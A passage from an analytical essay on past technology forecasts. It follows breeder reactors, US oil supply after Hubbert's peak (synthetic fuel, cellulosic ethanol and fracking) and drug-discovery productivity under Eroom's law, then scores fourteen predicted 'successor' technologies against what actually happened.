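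India's atomic energy department once projected 20 GW of nuclear capacity by 2020 and 275 GW by 2052, with breeders supplying nearly all of the 2052 total. On 30 November 2026, India started another heavy-water reactor. It will bring the national operator's fleet to 9.48 GW, according to IANS's *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Plant achieves first criticality* (2026).

Russia has gone furthest with fast reactors. Its BN-800 has supplied power commercially since 2016 and now runs on fuel containing plutonium. Russia is also building a 300-megawatt fast reactor cooled by lead, which, unlike sodium, does not burn, and plans a larger sodium-cooled one. China is building two 600-megawatt fast reactors on its south-east coast, begun in 2017 and 2020, but publishes little about them. Russia supplied enriched uranium for the first Chinese reactor's initial fuel, so that reactor too began without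 relying on bred plutonium.

### Scoring the breeder

Cheap uranium was predicted to run out by 2000, but it had not run out a quarter-century later. Breeders are not in wide use either, 42 years after the date the AEC gave. Russia sells electricity from the BN-600 and BN-800 to ordinary customers, but two reactors in one country are not a commercial fleet. Politics cut short the American and French projects, so lost funding explains part of the failure, but not all of it, because Japan, Russia and India kept funding breeders for decades.

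Nuclear capacity never returned to doubling every ten years. Even a breeder that worked perfectly would probably not have changed that, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors for reasons largely unrelated to the price of uranium.

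## Oil supply: synthetic fuel, plant-based ethanol and fracking

American wells produced 3.5 billion barrels of crude oil in 1970, about 9.6 million a day. By 2008 output had fallen by almost half. During the decline, Congress chose two replacements and set targets for specific years: synthetic fuel from coal and shale, under a 1980 law, and ethanol from inedible plant material, under a 2007 law. Both missed their targets by a wide margin. Oil output then rose past its old peak because drilling companies had found a way to extract oil from rock previously too tight to produce it.

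### Hubbert's peak

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast the 1970 peak fourteen years ahead. The method, as Hubbert (1956) explained in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, starts from a graph of annual production. The curve begins at zero and must return to zero when the oil is gone, and the area under it equals all the oil that anyone will ever produce:

total production = ∫ P(t) dt

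A forecaster who has estimated the total amount of oil that can be produced has little freedom in drawing the rest of the production curve. Hubbert put the American total at 150 billion barrels, of which 52.5 billion had already been produced. Output was still rising, and the remaining oil also had to cover a long decline, so the peak had to come in about 1965. Raising the total to 200 billion barrels delayed the peak only until about 1970.

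Hubbert drew these curves by hand, but a rough calculation gives a similar date. If the curve is symmetrical, production peaks when half the oil is gone. Half of 150 billion barrels is 75 billion, which was 22.5 billion more than the country had already produced. At the 1955 rate of 2.4 billion barrels a year, it would reach that point in a little over nine years.

The forecast's weak point was its total, which counted only oil that the techniques of the day could recover. Hubbert expected better techniques to slow the decline after the peak. But the same paper included the production curve for Illinois, which had a second, much higher peak because prospectors had begun using seismographs in 1937. Deming (2023) argues in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* that this example should have ruled out any forecast based on a single curve. That is a fair objection to predicting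 permanent decline, though Hubbert's upper estimate gave the right year for the peak.

Deming also says that events proved Hubbert's critics right, which is too generous to them. According to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*, the US Geological Survey estimated that the country had up to 590 billion barrels of oil, enough to meet projected demand beyond the end of the century. The oil may well have been there, but for nearly forty years companies could not extract it fast enough to stop production from declining.

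Hubbert expected breeder reactors to supply energy in the long run and pointed out that coal and oil shale could provide liquid fuel. Congress took up the idea of making liquid fuel from coal and shale after oil prices quadrupled in the 1970s and jumped again with the Iranian revolution.

### Half a million barrels a day by 1987

The US Congress's *Energy Security Act* (1980) set a goal of at least 500,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* traces the first figure to the amount of oil the American military used each day. That figure therefore reflected how much fuel the government wanted, and engineers had no comparable plant from which to estimate how much they could make.

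The act created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that could offer private companies up to $88 billion in loans, loan guarantees and guaranteed prices. That December, the Christian Science Monitor judged in *Syn fuels* that industry was unlikely to meet either goal.

Coal contains much less hydrogen than oil, so a synthetic fuel plant has to add hydrogen or turn the coal into gas and then into a liquid. According to energy economist Hans Landsberg in Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*, a plant making 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 to $4.5 billion, use 7 million tons of coal a year and probably run at over 1,000 °F (540 °C) and 3,000 pounds per square inch. Nobody had built one, but meeting the 1987 goal would have required ten, at a total cost of $35 to $45 billion, and meeting the 1992 goal would have required forty.

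Oil shale contains a rubbery solid called kerogen rather than liquid oil, and the kerogen turns into oil when heated. Exxon's Colony project in Colorado was the largest attempt to produce oil this way commercially. Hayes (1982), in *The Colony Shale Oil Project*, gave its target as 47,000 barrels a day from early 1986. Exxon would have had to mine 66,000 tons of rock a day, or 1.4 tons per barrel, crush it into half-inch pieces and heat it to 900 °F.

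Exxon withdrew in May 1982. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oil shale* reported that the estimated cost had risen from $2–3 billion to $5–6 billion, while the world oil price had dropped by about $6 a barrel in a few months. Graham Taylor of the Colorado Energy Research Institute blamed the cost increase on early designs that were too simple, since more detailed ones called for better steel and higher temperatures. Rosario Ilacqua, an energy analyst, said that whenever the price of oil rose, the cost of these projects rose faster, and that it was hard to compete with conventional drilling.

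By February 1983 the corporation had received more than 90 proposals and rejected most of them as too weak or immature. Rothberg (1983), in *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy*, a briefing for Congress, wrote that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. That was 6 to 12 per cent of the goal. Companies kept pulling out as oil prices fell, and Congress abolished the corporation in December 1985, effective April 1986. The 1980 act had provided for it to last until at least 1992.

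Landsberg thought the production targets had done harm, because the government should have been paying to learn how the plants worked. One coal plant, Great Plains in North Dakota, did last. It began making synthetic gas commercially in 1984, and its private owners abandoned it the next year, but a later owner ran it for decades.

### Would expensive oil have saved shale?

The shale plant that Union Oil, later called Unocal, finished in Colorado in 1983 is a direct test of how much the falling oil price mattered, because the government guaranteed a price for its oil. Engineers designed it to produce 10,000 barrels a day for 330 days a year and to break even with oil at $42, but they took more than three years to ship the first oil. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Unocal to Close the Nation’s Last Shale Oil Project*, output peaked in 1990 at 1.5 million barrels, 45 per cent of the design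 figure. The government guaranteed an average of $49.77 a barrel that year for oil worth about $24, and the plant still lost $7 million. Unocal stopped production in June 1991.

The company's chairman said that, at its actual output, the plant needed to sell its oil for well over $50 a barrel. That is over $35 in 1981 money, roughly what American refiners paid for oil that year, when prices were near their height. The plant would therefore have struggled to cover its costs even if oil had stayed as expensive as it was when Exxon and Unocal were building. Cheap oil ended the programme sooner, but the process also worked much less well than its designers had expected.

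### Ethanol from stalks and wood

*Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz, 2012) counts the 1980 programme and the 2007 fuel mandate among three "crash programs" that followed energy shocks. In January 2006, after another rise in oil prices, President George W. Bush set a goal of making ethanol from wood chips, stalks and grass competitive within six years. In 2007 Congress required fuel suppliers to use rising amounts of such fuel, reaching 16 billion gallons in 2022. That is about a million barrels a day, though ethanol holds only two-thirds as much energy as petrol.

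American distillers already made ethanol from the starch in corn kernels, which enzymes easily break into sugar. Cellulose, the main material of plant cell walls, also consists of chains of sugar molecules, but these pack together into tough fibres surrounded by a glue-like substance called lignin. Producers have to open up this structure with steam or acid before enzymes can reach the cellulose. Some of the sugars released have five carbon atoms instead of six, and ordinary yeast cannot ferment those. Chemists had solved each step on a small scale, but in factories, bales of corn stalks brought in soil and stones, which wore out and clogged the machines.

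The law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduce the requirement if it expected too little fuel. The table gives all amounts in millions of gallons of ethanol or its energy equivalent.

| Year | Required by the 2007 law | Requirement after EPA's cuts | Approximate output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6–7 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6–7 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10, later cancelled | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
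| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 140 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 190 |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | 250 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 310 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 400 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 500 |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | 560 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 670 |

EPA's requirements for 2010 to 2012 were only about 2 to 7 per cent of the volumes set in the law, but still higher than actual output. In January 2013 a federal court threw out the 2012 requirement because the agency had deliberately made an optimistic projection to encourage the industry. Some of the later requirements match output closely only because EPA set or revised them after the year had ended.

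The output column overstates cellulosic ethanol production because EPA began counting gas collected from landfills and similar sources as cellulosic fuel in 2014, and this gas has made up nearly all of the total since. Ethanol production itself peaked at around 10 million gallons a year, less than 0.2 per cent of what the law required for 2017. Three large plants opened in Iowa and Kansas in 2014 and 2015 with a combined capacity of 75 million gallons, and all three had stopped commercial production by the end of 2019.

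Oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, just as these plants were starting up. This discouraged investors, but it probably did less harm than the 1980s price fall did to shale. Refiners could buy a credit from EPA instead of cellulosic fuel, and a formula raised the credit's price when petrol was cheap. This gave producers some protection from falling prices, but they still could not run their plants near capacity. Production of corn ethanol, which needed no new process, grew to around 15 billion gallons a year.

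### Wells that turn sideways

Fracking, which neither law had mentioned, caused part of the fall in oil prices after 2014. Underground heat turns kerogen into oil over millions of years. Some of the oil seeps into porous rock, where a vertical well can tap it, but much of it stays in or near the shale where it formed. The Colorado rock that Exxon wanted to mine had never become hot enough to produce oil. In other places, such as the Bakken formation beneath North Dakota and Montana, the kerogen had turned into oil, but the pores were so small and poorly connected that the oil barely flowed.

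To extract the oil, a crew drills down a mile or two, then steers the drill sideways and follows the oil-bearing layer for another mile or more. A horizontal well can drain more rock than a vertical one, which passes through only the thickness of the layer. In a process called hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, the crew then pumps in water, sand and chemicals at a pressure high enough to crack the rock, one section of the well at a time. The sand holds the cracks open so that oil can flow through them into the well.

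Both techniques were old. Engineers first fractured a well in Kansas in 1947, nine years before Hubbert's paper, and companies were drilling horizontal wells commercially by the 1980s. Drillers adapted them to shale mostly in gas fields. Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, drilled its first well in the Barnett Shale near Fort Worth in 1981. The company took until 1998 to find a cheap fracturing fluid, mostly water, that worked well there. Devon Energy bought Mitchell in 2002 and combined the fluid with horizontal drilling on a large scale.

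Many engineers doubted that the method would work for oil, whose molecules are larger than those of natural gas. Companies tried it in the Montana part of the Bakken from about 2000 and had a major success in North Dakota in 2006, when rising prices made the experiments worthwhile. Development took more than 25 years from Mitchell's first Barnett well, about as long as for the two disk-recording methods. Most of that time had passed before anyone counted on the method to raise oil output.

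The federal government helped a little. The Department of Energy paid for research on gas-bearing shale from the 1970s, and in 1980 Congress introduced a tax credit for gas from rock that doesn't release it easily. The research was meant to produce gas rather than oil, and it cost on the order of $100 million, compared with the $88 billion planned for synthetic fuel.

### What the forecasters saw

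American crude output fell to a low of about 5.0 million barrels a day in 2008. It passed its 1970 peak in 2018 and reached a record 13.7 million in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). As of early December 2026, the latest record was 14.088 million, according to *Producción de petróleo en EEUU alcanza récord de 14.088 mil1* (Flores, 2026). About two-thirds of the 2025 total came from three regions where fracking is now the standard method: the Permian in Texas and New Mexico, the Eagle Ford in Texas, and the Bakken.

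In 2008 the EIA's main forecast was that output would rise to 6.3 million barrels a day in 2018 and then decline. The agency expected the increase to come from deep water in the Gulf of Mexico and from techniques for extracting more oil from old fields. Actual output in 2018 was about 11.0 million barrels a day, about 74 per cent higher than forecast. In 2012, with the boom well under way, the agency still forecast 6.7 million for 2020, a level that output passed in 2013.

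A few specialists did better. In the late 1990s Leigh Price, a geochemist at the US Geological Survey, argued in an unpublished paper that the Bakken had generated hundreds of billions of barrels of oil. In April 2008 the Survey estimated that companies could recover 3.0 to 4.3 billion barrels from it with existing technology, about 25 times its 1995 estimate. By then drillers were buying up land. Still, only a bold forecaster would have concluded in 2008 that national output would more than double in ten years, because this evidence concerned one formation and Price's figure was for oil in the ground, most of which nobody can extract.

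Economists who had argued for decades that ingenuity would overcome scarcity were closer to the outcome than the EIA. Deming cites Richard Gonzalez, who in 1957 predicted that better techniques and new discoveries would make totals of 150 to 200 billion barrels look too low. Cumulative production reached 239 billion by the end of 2021. Gonzalez was right about the total, but his argument was also compatible with the long decline, and an oil company could not have used it to work out which technique to develop or when it would be ready.

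Shale producers could also adjust to prices in a way that Exxon could not at Colony, where it faced spending $5 to $6 billion before it sold a barrel. A fracked well costs millions of dollars and yields much of its oil in the first few years, so a company can stop drilling when prices fall and start again when they recover.

The disadvantage is that companies have to keep drilling. Wells in the lower 48 states, excluding the Gulf, produced about 11.3 million barrels a day in 2025, and EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) attributes 2.9 million of that to wells drilled during the year. Without those new wells, output would have fallen by about a quarter from 2024.

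### Production recovered without the named fuels

Hubbert's limit took effect in 1970, which matched one of his estimates but was five years later than his preferred date of 1965. It held for 38 years. Hubbert had presented it as the start of a final decline, but it was a limit on what the drilling methods of those years could produce.

Synthetic fuel from coal and shale never came into wide use in the United States, and its first target date passed 39 years ago. Cellulosic ethanol is still not in wide use 16 years after the first annual requirement. Low oil prices hurt both. Congress also cut off funding for synthetic fuel, but the ethanol mandate stayed in force and the ethanol plants failed anyway.

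Oil output grew by an average of 6 per cent a year from 2008 to 2025, faster than the 2.5 per cent a year between 1955 and 1970, so the trend returned when measured by growth rate. Growth has since slowed, and the EIA expects output to average 13.8 million barrels a day in 2026, less than 1 per cent above 2025. The recovery also came too late to bring output back to the level implied by the earlier trend. If output had kept growing at 2.5 per cent a year after 1970, it would have reached about 37 million barrels a day in 2025, nearly three times the actual figure.

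## Drug discovery: cheaper searching without cheaper drugs

Oil output recovered without the fuels Congress had chosen. Drug companies, by contrast, adopted three successor technologies that their leaders had counted on. Each made part of the research far cheaper, but the cost of producing a new drug kept rising.

### Halving every nine years

Jack Scannell, then a financial analyst of drug companies, and three colleagues published the standard measurement in 2012, in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved and divided by the industry's spending on research and development (R&D), adjusted for inflation. From 1950 to 2010, the number of drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years:

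drugs per billion dollars after t years = starting number × 2^(−t/9)

A billion dollars bought about one-hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950. The number halved about every nine years, and the cost of each drug rose by 8 per cent a year. Scannell and colleagues named this pattern Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. A 2026 review, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, puts the fall at about 80-fold, or a halving every nine and a half years.

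FDA approvals of new drugs held at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug kept growing, according to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Counting approvals is a crude measure because it gives a Covid vaccine the same weight as a drug that hardly anyone needs. Growing profits, however, covered the rising costs until around 2000. In the early 1960s the industry earned about twice as much as it spent on research, and it now spends more than it earns.

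### Three ways to search faster

Medicinal chemists traditionally made new compounds one at a time. Combinatorial chemistry makes them in batches by joining a set of building blocks in every possible combination. The chemist attaches the first blocks to tiny plastic beads, mixes the beads, splits them into new portions and adds a different second block to each portion. With 20 blocks at each of three steps, 60 reactions produce 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20) different compounds.

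High-throughput screening tests large collections of compounds by machine. Robots put each compound into a small well with a protein that researchers believe is involved in a disease, and a detector picks out the wells where the compound affects the protein. Genomics, the study of an organism's whole set of genes, was meant to identify these proteins, which the industry calls targets.

The 2012 paper collected figures for how much these inputs improved, and Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, repeat them:

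| Input | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Compounds one chemist could make in a year | perhaps 800 times more, over the 1980s and 1990s |
| Cost of screening a collection against a protein | a tenth of its mid-1990s level |
| DNA sequencing | over a billion times faster since the 1970s |
| Labour needed to work out a protein's structure | at least 1,000 times less than fifty years earlier |

The first human genome took more than ten years and cost three billion dollars. By 2016, according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, a laboratory could sequence one in a few days for a thousand dollars.

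The clearest forecasts were about genomics. In 1996 Jürgen Drews, head of research at the Swiss company Roche, estimated that genomics would yield 3,000 to 10,000 new drug targets. All existing drugs then acted on fewer than 500. In 2001 the Boston Consulting Group calculated that genomic methods could take about $300 million off the $880 million cost of a new drug and save two years. The same year, the geneticists Francis Collins and Victor McKusick predicted that gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness would be on sale by 2020.

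Backers of combinatorial chemistry and automated screening seem to have been more willing to invest money than to predict when results would come. Glaxo, for example, paid about $533 million in 1995 for Affymax, a specialist in both. Companies paid for these tools because they expected that searching more compounds at a lower cost would produce more drugs for the same money.

### Why the savings did not reach the final cost

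Cheaper searching has not made drugs cheaper, partly because of the same arithmetic that limits multicore processors. Suppose that making and screening compounds accounts for a fifth of the cost of a drug. Making that work 800 times cheaper would reduce the total by just under 20 per cent, because the other four-fifths would cost as much as before. The same limit applies to any input that is getting cheaper, including AI reasoning.

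Most of the remaining cost comes from testing drugs in people. Phase 1 trials check safety and dose in a few dozen volunteers, phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in up to several thousand. Only about 10 per cent of the drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, and failures account for about three-quarters of development costs. Better searching could save far more than it costs if it found better candidates for trials. If the success rate doubled to 20 per cent, a company would need to test five candidates per approval instead of ten.

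But Scannell and Bosley report that drug candidates were more likely to fail in trials in the 2010s than in the 1970s. The 2012 paper gave four causes for the long decline, and Scannell says in an interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that he still considers them broadly right.

Scannell and his colleagues called the first cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new pop song would struggle if every Beatles record were free, and a new drug has to compete with old ones that become very cheap when their patents expire. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and over 90 per cent by the early 2020s. Regulators have also become more cautious since the thalidomide disaster, and each new scandal tends to add requirements that are rarely removed. Scannell would now describe this caution as a change in what society accepts, since few people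 would want to return to the 1950s, when doctors used patients as "experimental material".

The paper's other two causes were habits of the industry. Highly profitable companies responded to problems by adding staff and money. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a compound's chances in patients, which the paper called the "basic research–brute force" bias. This bias most directly explains why the three successors disappointed, and Scannell and James Bosley focused on it in their 2016 paper.

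### A better test or a million more compounds

Every test before human trials is a way of predicting whether a compound will help patients. Scannell and Bosley call how well a test does this its predictive validity, and they measure it by the correlation between compounds' scores in the test and their later results in people. A test with a correlation of 1 ranks compounds in the same order as their results in people, and a test with a correlation of 0 ranks them no better than chance.

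Their model treats both results as normally distributed. Suppose that one compound in a hundred would succeed in patients, and that the company takes forward only those with the highest test scores. The model then gives the share of the chosen compounds that would succeed:

| Correlation with results in patients | Taking the best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 | Best 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
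| 0.4 | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 67% | 79% |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps as much as screening a hundred times as many compounds. The effect of lowering it matters more for Eroom's law. If a company moves from a test with a correlation of 0.6 to one with 0.4, its success rate falls from 52 to 35 per cent even if it screens a hundred times as many compounds.

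Adding more tests does not make up for weak ones either. In Scannell and Bosley's example, a tenth of the compounds are good and each test passes the top tenth. Finding one good compound means screening 14 compounds with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, or 70 with three at 0.6. The single test also lets through a smaller proportion of bad compounds.

Antibiotic research shows how this happens. Nearly all the antibiotics in use were on sale by 1970, and researchers had found many of them by checking whether a substance killed bacteria in a dish or cured an infected animal. Between 1995 and 2001, GlaxoSmithKline and one of its predecessors used bacterial genomes to choose target proteins, then ran 67 automated screens against the isolated proteins with collections of up to half a million compounds. The company reported in 2007 that the screens had produced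 five leads, meaning compounds worth developing further. One difficulty was that a compound can block an isolated protein but be unable to enter a living bacterium, and the new screens tested only the first, while the older, slower tests checked for both at once.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the industry's average test got worse because the good tests fell out of use once they had succeeded. Animal models of infection and high blood pressure identified effective drugs, which became cheap generics and left little reason to look for more. Research then moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancer, where the available models predict poorly. About 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, based on results from models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considers inadequate.

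A company that develops a better model also has trouble profiting from it. Once its early trials reveal which target works, competitors can design their own drugs against that target without paying for the model. Patents protect new molecules much better, so private money goes into chemistry.

This argument's weakness is that hardly anyone can measure predictive validity. Measuring it properly would require giving patients many compounds, including those the test rejected. Scannell and Bosley present the decline in average validity as a hypothesis, and their model shows only that a small decline would have been enough. Their hypothesis is still better than the usual explanation that earlier researchers picked the low-hanging fruit, which explains little unless someone can define which drugs were easy to find without relying on the fact that researchers had already found them.

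### The decline stops around 2010

*Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reported that the decline ended around 2010 and a modest rise followed. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then. Scannell was less encouraging in the interview with Lubroth, saying that drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat". If so, spending must have roughly doubled too.

Many of the additional drugs treat rare diseases and so have fewer eligible patients, which means that the number of approvals exaggerates the benefit to the public. But genomics does deserve some belated credit for the recovery. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can build a laboratory model with the same fault and choose trial patients who have it, so laboratory tests predict trial results much better. The same methods have helped much less with common diseases, in which many genes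 each play a small part.

### Drugs designed with AI

The latest predicted successor is AI, which companies use to choose targets, design molecules and predict how they will behave. As of mid-November 2026, the FDA had approved no drug discovered this way, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

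In zasocitinib's two main trials, about 70 per cent of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. A further trial compared it with deucravacitinib, an existing pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. Skin cleared completely in 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to zasocitinib's more selective and longer-lasting effect.

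It is less clear whether this counts as a success for AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the compound, used physical simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 molecules. Its head of research told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Computers helped find a better molecule for a promising target that was already known, and that part of the work had been getting easier for decades.

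Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a harder test, because AI suggested both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in June 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. That is promising, since lung capacity normally declines in this disease, but 71 patients divided among several groups are too few to show whether the drug works. A phase 3 trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026, and its main results are due around October 2029.

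Other AI candidates have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that drugs found with AI have tended to do better than others in phase 1 but may lose that advantage later. Such a pattern would fit Scannell and Bosley's argument, because phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while phase 2 begins to test whether the theory of the disease was right.

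Scannell told Lubroth that an AI system trained on results from unrealistic laboratory models will only produce wrong answers faster. He is more hopeful about companies that start with human data or realistic models and use AI to do more with them. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success of human studies* reports that some firms now address the bottleneck directly by simulating a trial's outcome before anyone runs it. The potential savings are large. When a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy failed a late-stage trial in 2026, the company lost $30 billion in market value.

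Optimists can also point to the history of electric power, an analogy Scannell borrows from the physician and writer David Shaywitz. American factories first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the old belts and shafts, so productivity changed little. It rose only over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt factories around small motors at each workplace. Drug companies may need a similar reorganisation before AI makes much difference. But they have already had about 20 or 30 years to reorganise around mass screening, and its promised savings have not appeared.

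### Scoring the three successors

The decline was real, but it did not come from the limit the new tools were meant to remove. Chemists can make a practically unlimited number of compounds, and many targets remain untried. Some older methods, such as experimenting freely on patients, also still worked, but companies gave them up for ethical reasons.

All three successors quickly entered wide use. Automated screening and large compound collections were routine at major companies by about 2000, and sequencing became routine soon afterwards. The backers of combinatorial chemistry and screening gave few dates, so any delay is hard to measure. But combinatorial chemistry did badly at finding drugs. David Newman and Gordon Cragg surveyed the drugs approved from 1981 to 2010 and found only one that originated in a combinatorial collection, the cancer drug sorafenib. Chemists did often use the method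 to improve compounds they already had.

By 2020, Collins and McKusick's deadline, gene-based drugs had not transformed the treatment of diabetes, high blood pressure or mental illness. The biggest recent advance in diabetes treatment, the GLP-1 drugs, came from research on a gut hormone. Genetics did lead to a new class of cholesterol drugs, first approved in 2015, after researchers found that a particular gene was inactive in some people with unusually low cholesterol.

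The number of new drugs per billion dollars did not return to an earlier rate of improvement. The Boston Consulting Group had expected the cost of a drug to fall by a third, but going by the nine-year trend, it doubled between 2001 and 2010. The number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly level since then, mostly because of better-matched tests for rare diseases and some cancers. AI has not yet had time to affect it, and even if the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, that will be only one of perhaps fifty new drugs that year.

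## What the historical record shows

The six cases contain fourteen named successors. X-ray and electron-beam printing count as one successor because the same experts proposed both for the same job. AI-designed drugs are too recent to score.

| Named successor | Forecast made | Predicted arrival | Wide use | Did the original measure recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray or electron-beam chip printing | late 1970s | by the end of the 1980s | not yet | Yes, through better optical printing |
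| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) printing | late 1990s | about 2005 | 2019 | Yes, mostly through better optical printing, then EUV |
| Josephson junctions | 1975 | no date | not yet | Never stalled before 2003, thanks to silicon |
| Gallium arsenide processors | 1986 | no date | not yet | Never stalled before 2003, thanks to silicon |
| Molecular circuits | about 2002 | 2012 to 2017 | not yet | No |
| Several cores on one chip | 2001 | no date | 2005 | No |
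| Perpendicular disk recording | 1999 to 2002 | no date | 2005 | Yes, until about 2010, through the named successor |
| Heat-assisted recording (HAMR) | 2004 | by 2010 | late 2024 | No |
| Fast breeder reactor | 1969 | from 1984 | not yet | No |
| Synthetic fuel | 1980 | 1987 | not yet | Yes, after 2008, through fracking |
| Cellulosic ethanol | 2007 | from 2010 | not yet | Yes, after 2008, through fracking |
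| Combinatorial chemistry | 1990s | no date | by about 2000 | No, though the decline stopped around 2010 |
| Automated drug screening | 1990s | no date | by about 2000 | No, as above |
| Genomics | 1996 to 2001 | new drugs by 2020 | sequencing, early 2000s | No, as above |

Seven of the fourteen predicted successors have entered wide use. Only perpendicular recording clearly restored the trend it was meant to, and only for about five years. EUV helped make chip features smaller, but so did optical printing.

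Seven of the forecasts gave a date for the successor's arrival, and none of the seven technologies arrived by its date. EUV and HAMR each came 14 years late. The other five have still not arrived, 9 to 42 years after they were due, so the median delay is at least 16 years. The successors that arrived promptly all came from forecasts that gave no date, so they could not be counted as late.

### The successes nobody remembers

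These cases are well known, and people tend to remember a forecast because it failed expensively. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, describes how this distorts arguments about forecasting. Writers who think long-range forecasting works cite a few predictions that came true, while skeptics cite a few that failed badly.

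Successful handovers are also hard to find, because a trend that passes smoothly from one method to the next never looks stalled. Chipmakers moved from 436 nm light to 248 nm and then to 193 nm. The engineers who planned these changes were right, but few people write about them. The turbofan's replacement of the turbojet gets similarly little attention. A full list of successor forecasts would contain many more such cases, and its success rate would be higher than the table's.

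The table also leaves out some failures, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they were. It omits 157 nm light and patterned disk media, which their industries expected to adopt and did not. Many other proposals must have failed too early, or after too little spending, for anyone to record them. These probably don't cancel out the missing successes, since a proposal that never got far was seldom the one most experts named as the successor.

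Even a random sample of fourteen cases would give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If seven succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 77 per cent. These cases also aren't independent. The three drug-discovery tools are judged by the same disappointing measure, and silicon transistors beat both Josephson junctions and gallium arsenide.

### A hundred predictions from 1967

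Larger collections of forecasts avoid some of these problems. The best known is a list of a hundred technical innovations in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who thought each very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the whole list, which prevents cherry-picking.

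*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that each judge rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that it might still happen, and a 5 was labelled "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent passed. The judges rated the forecast of widespread computer use in business well and the forecast of human hibernation poorly.

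The panel was not unusually harsh. Andy Hines, a professional futurist, regraded the list alone and reported in a blog post that 49 per cent of the items had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 per cent had come close.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least ninety of the hundred to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. The wording leaves some room for doubt, but the book gives odds as high as five to one in favour of innovations on a separate "less likely" list, so they must have considered the main list safer than that. Elsewhere in the book, they expected fast breeder reactors to be "widely built in the 1980s and 1990s".

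Accuracy varied a great deal by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight, which included health, materials, defence and aerospace. Albright suggests that steady trends in the underlying technology helped the forecasts in computers and communication, because falling costs let more people experiment, which kept the trends going.

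The fourteen cases don't support placing extra trust in successor forecasts in computing. Four of the eight successors in chips, processors and disks entered wide use, compared with three of the six in energy and medicine. Kahn and Wiener had to foresee what people would do with cheaper computing, which they could get right without knowing which device would make it cheap, whereas a successor forecast has to name the device.

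A starting estimate of 45 per cent is probably too high for a successor forecast. Kahn and Wiener's predictions counted as correct if the innovation appeared at all within 33 years. The innovation did not have to displace an incumbent or return a particular measure to its old rate of growth.

### What goes with accuracy

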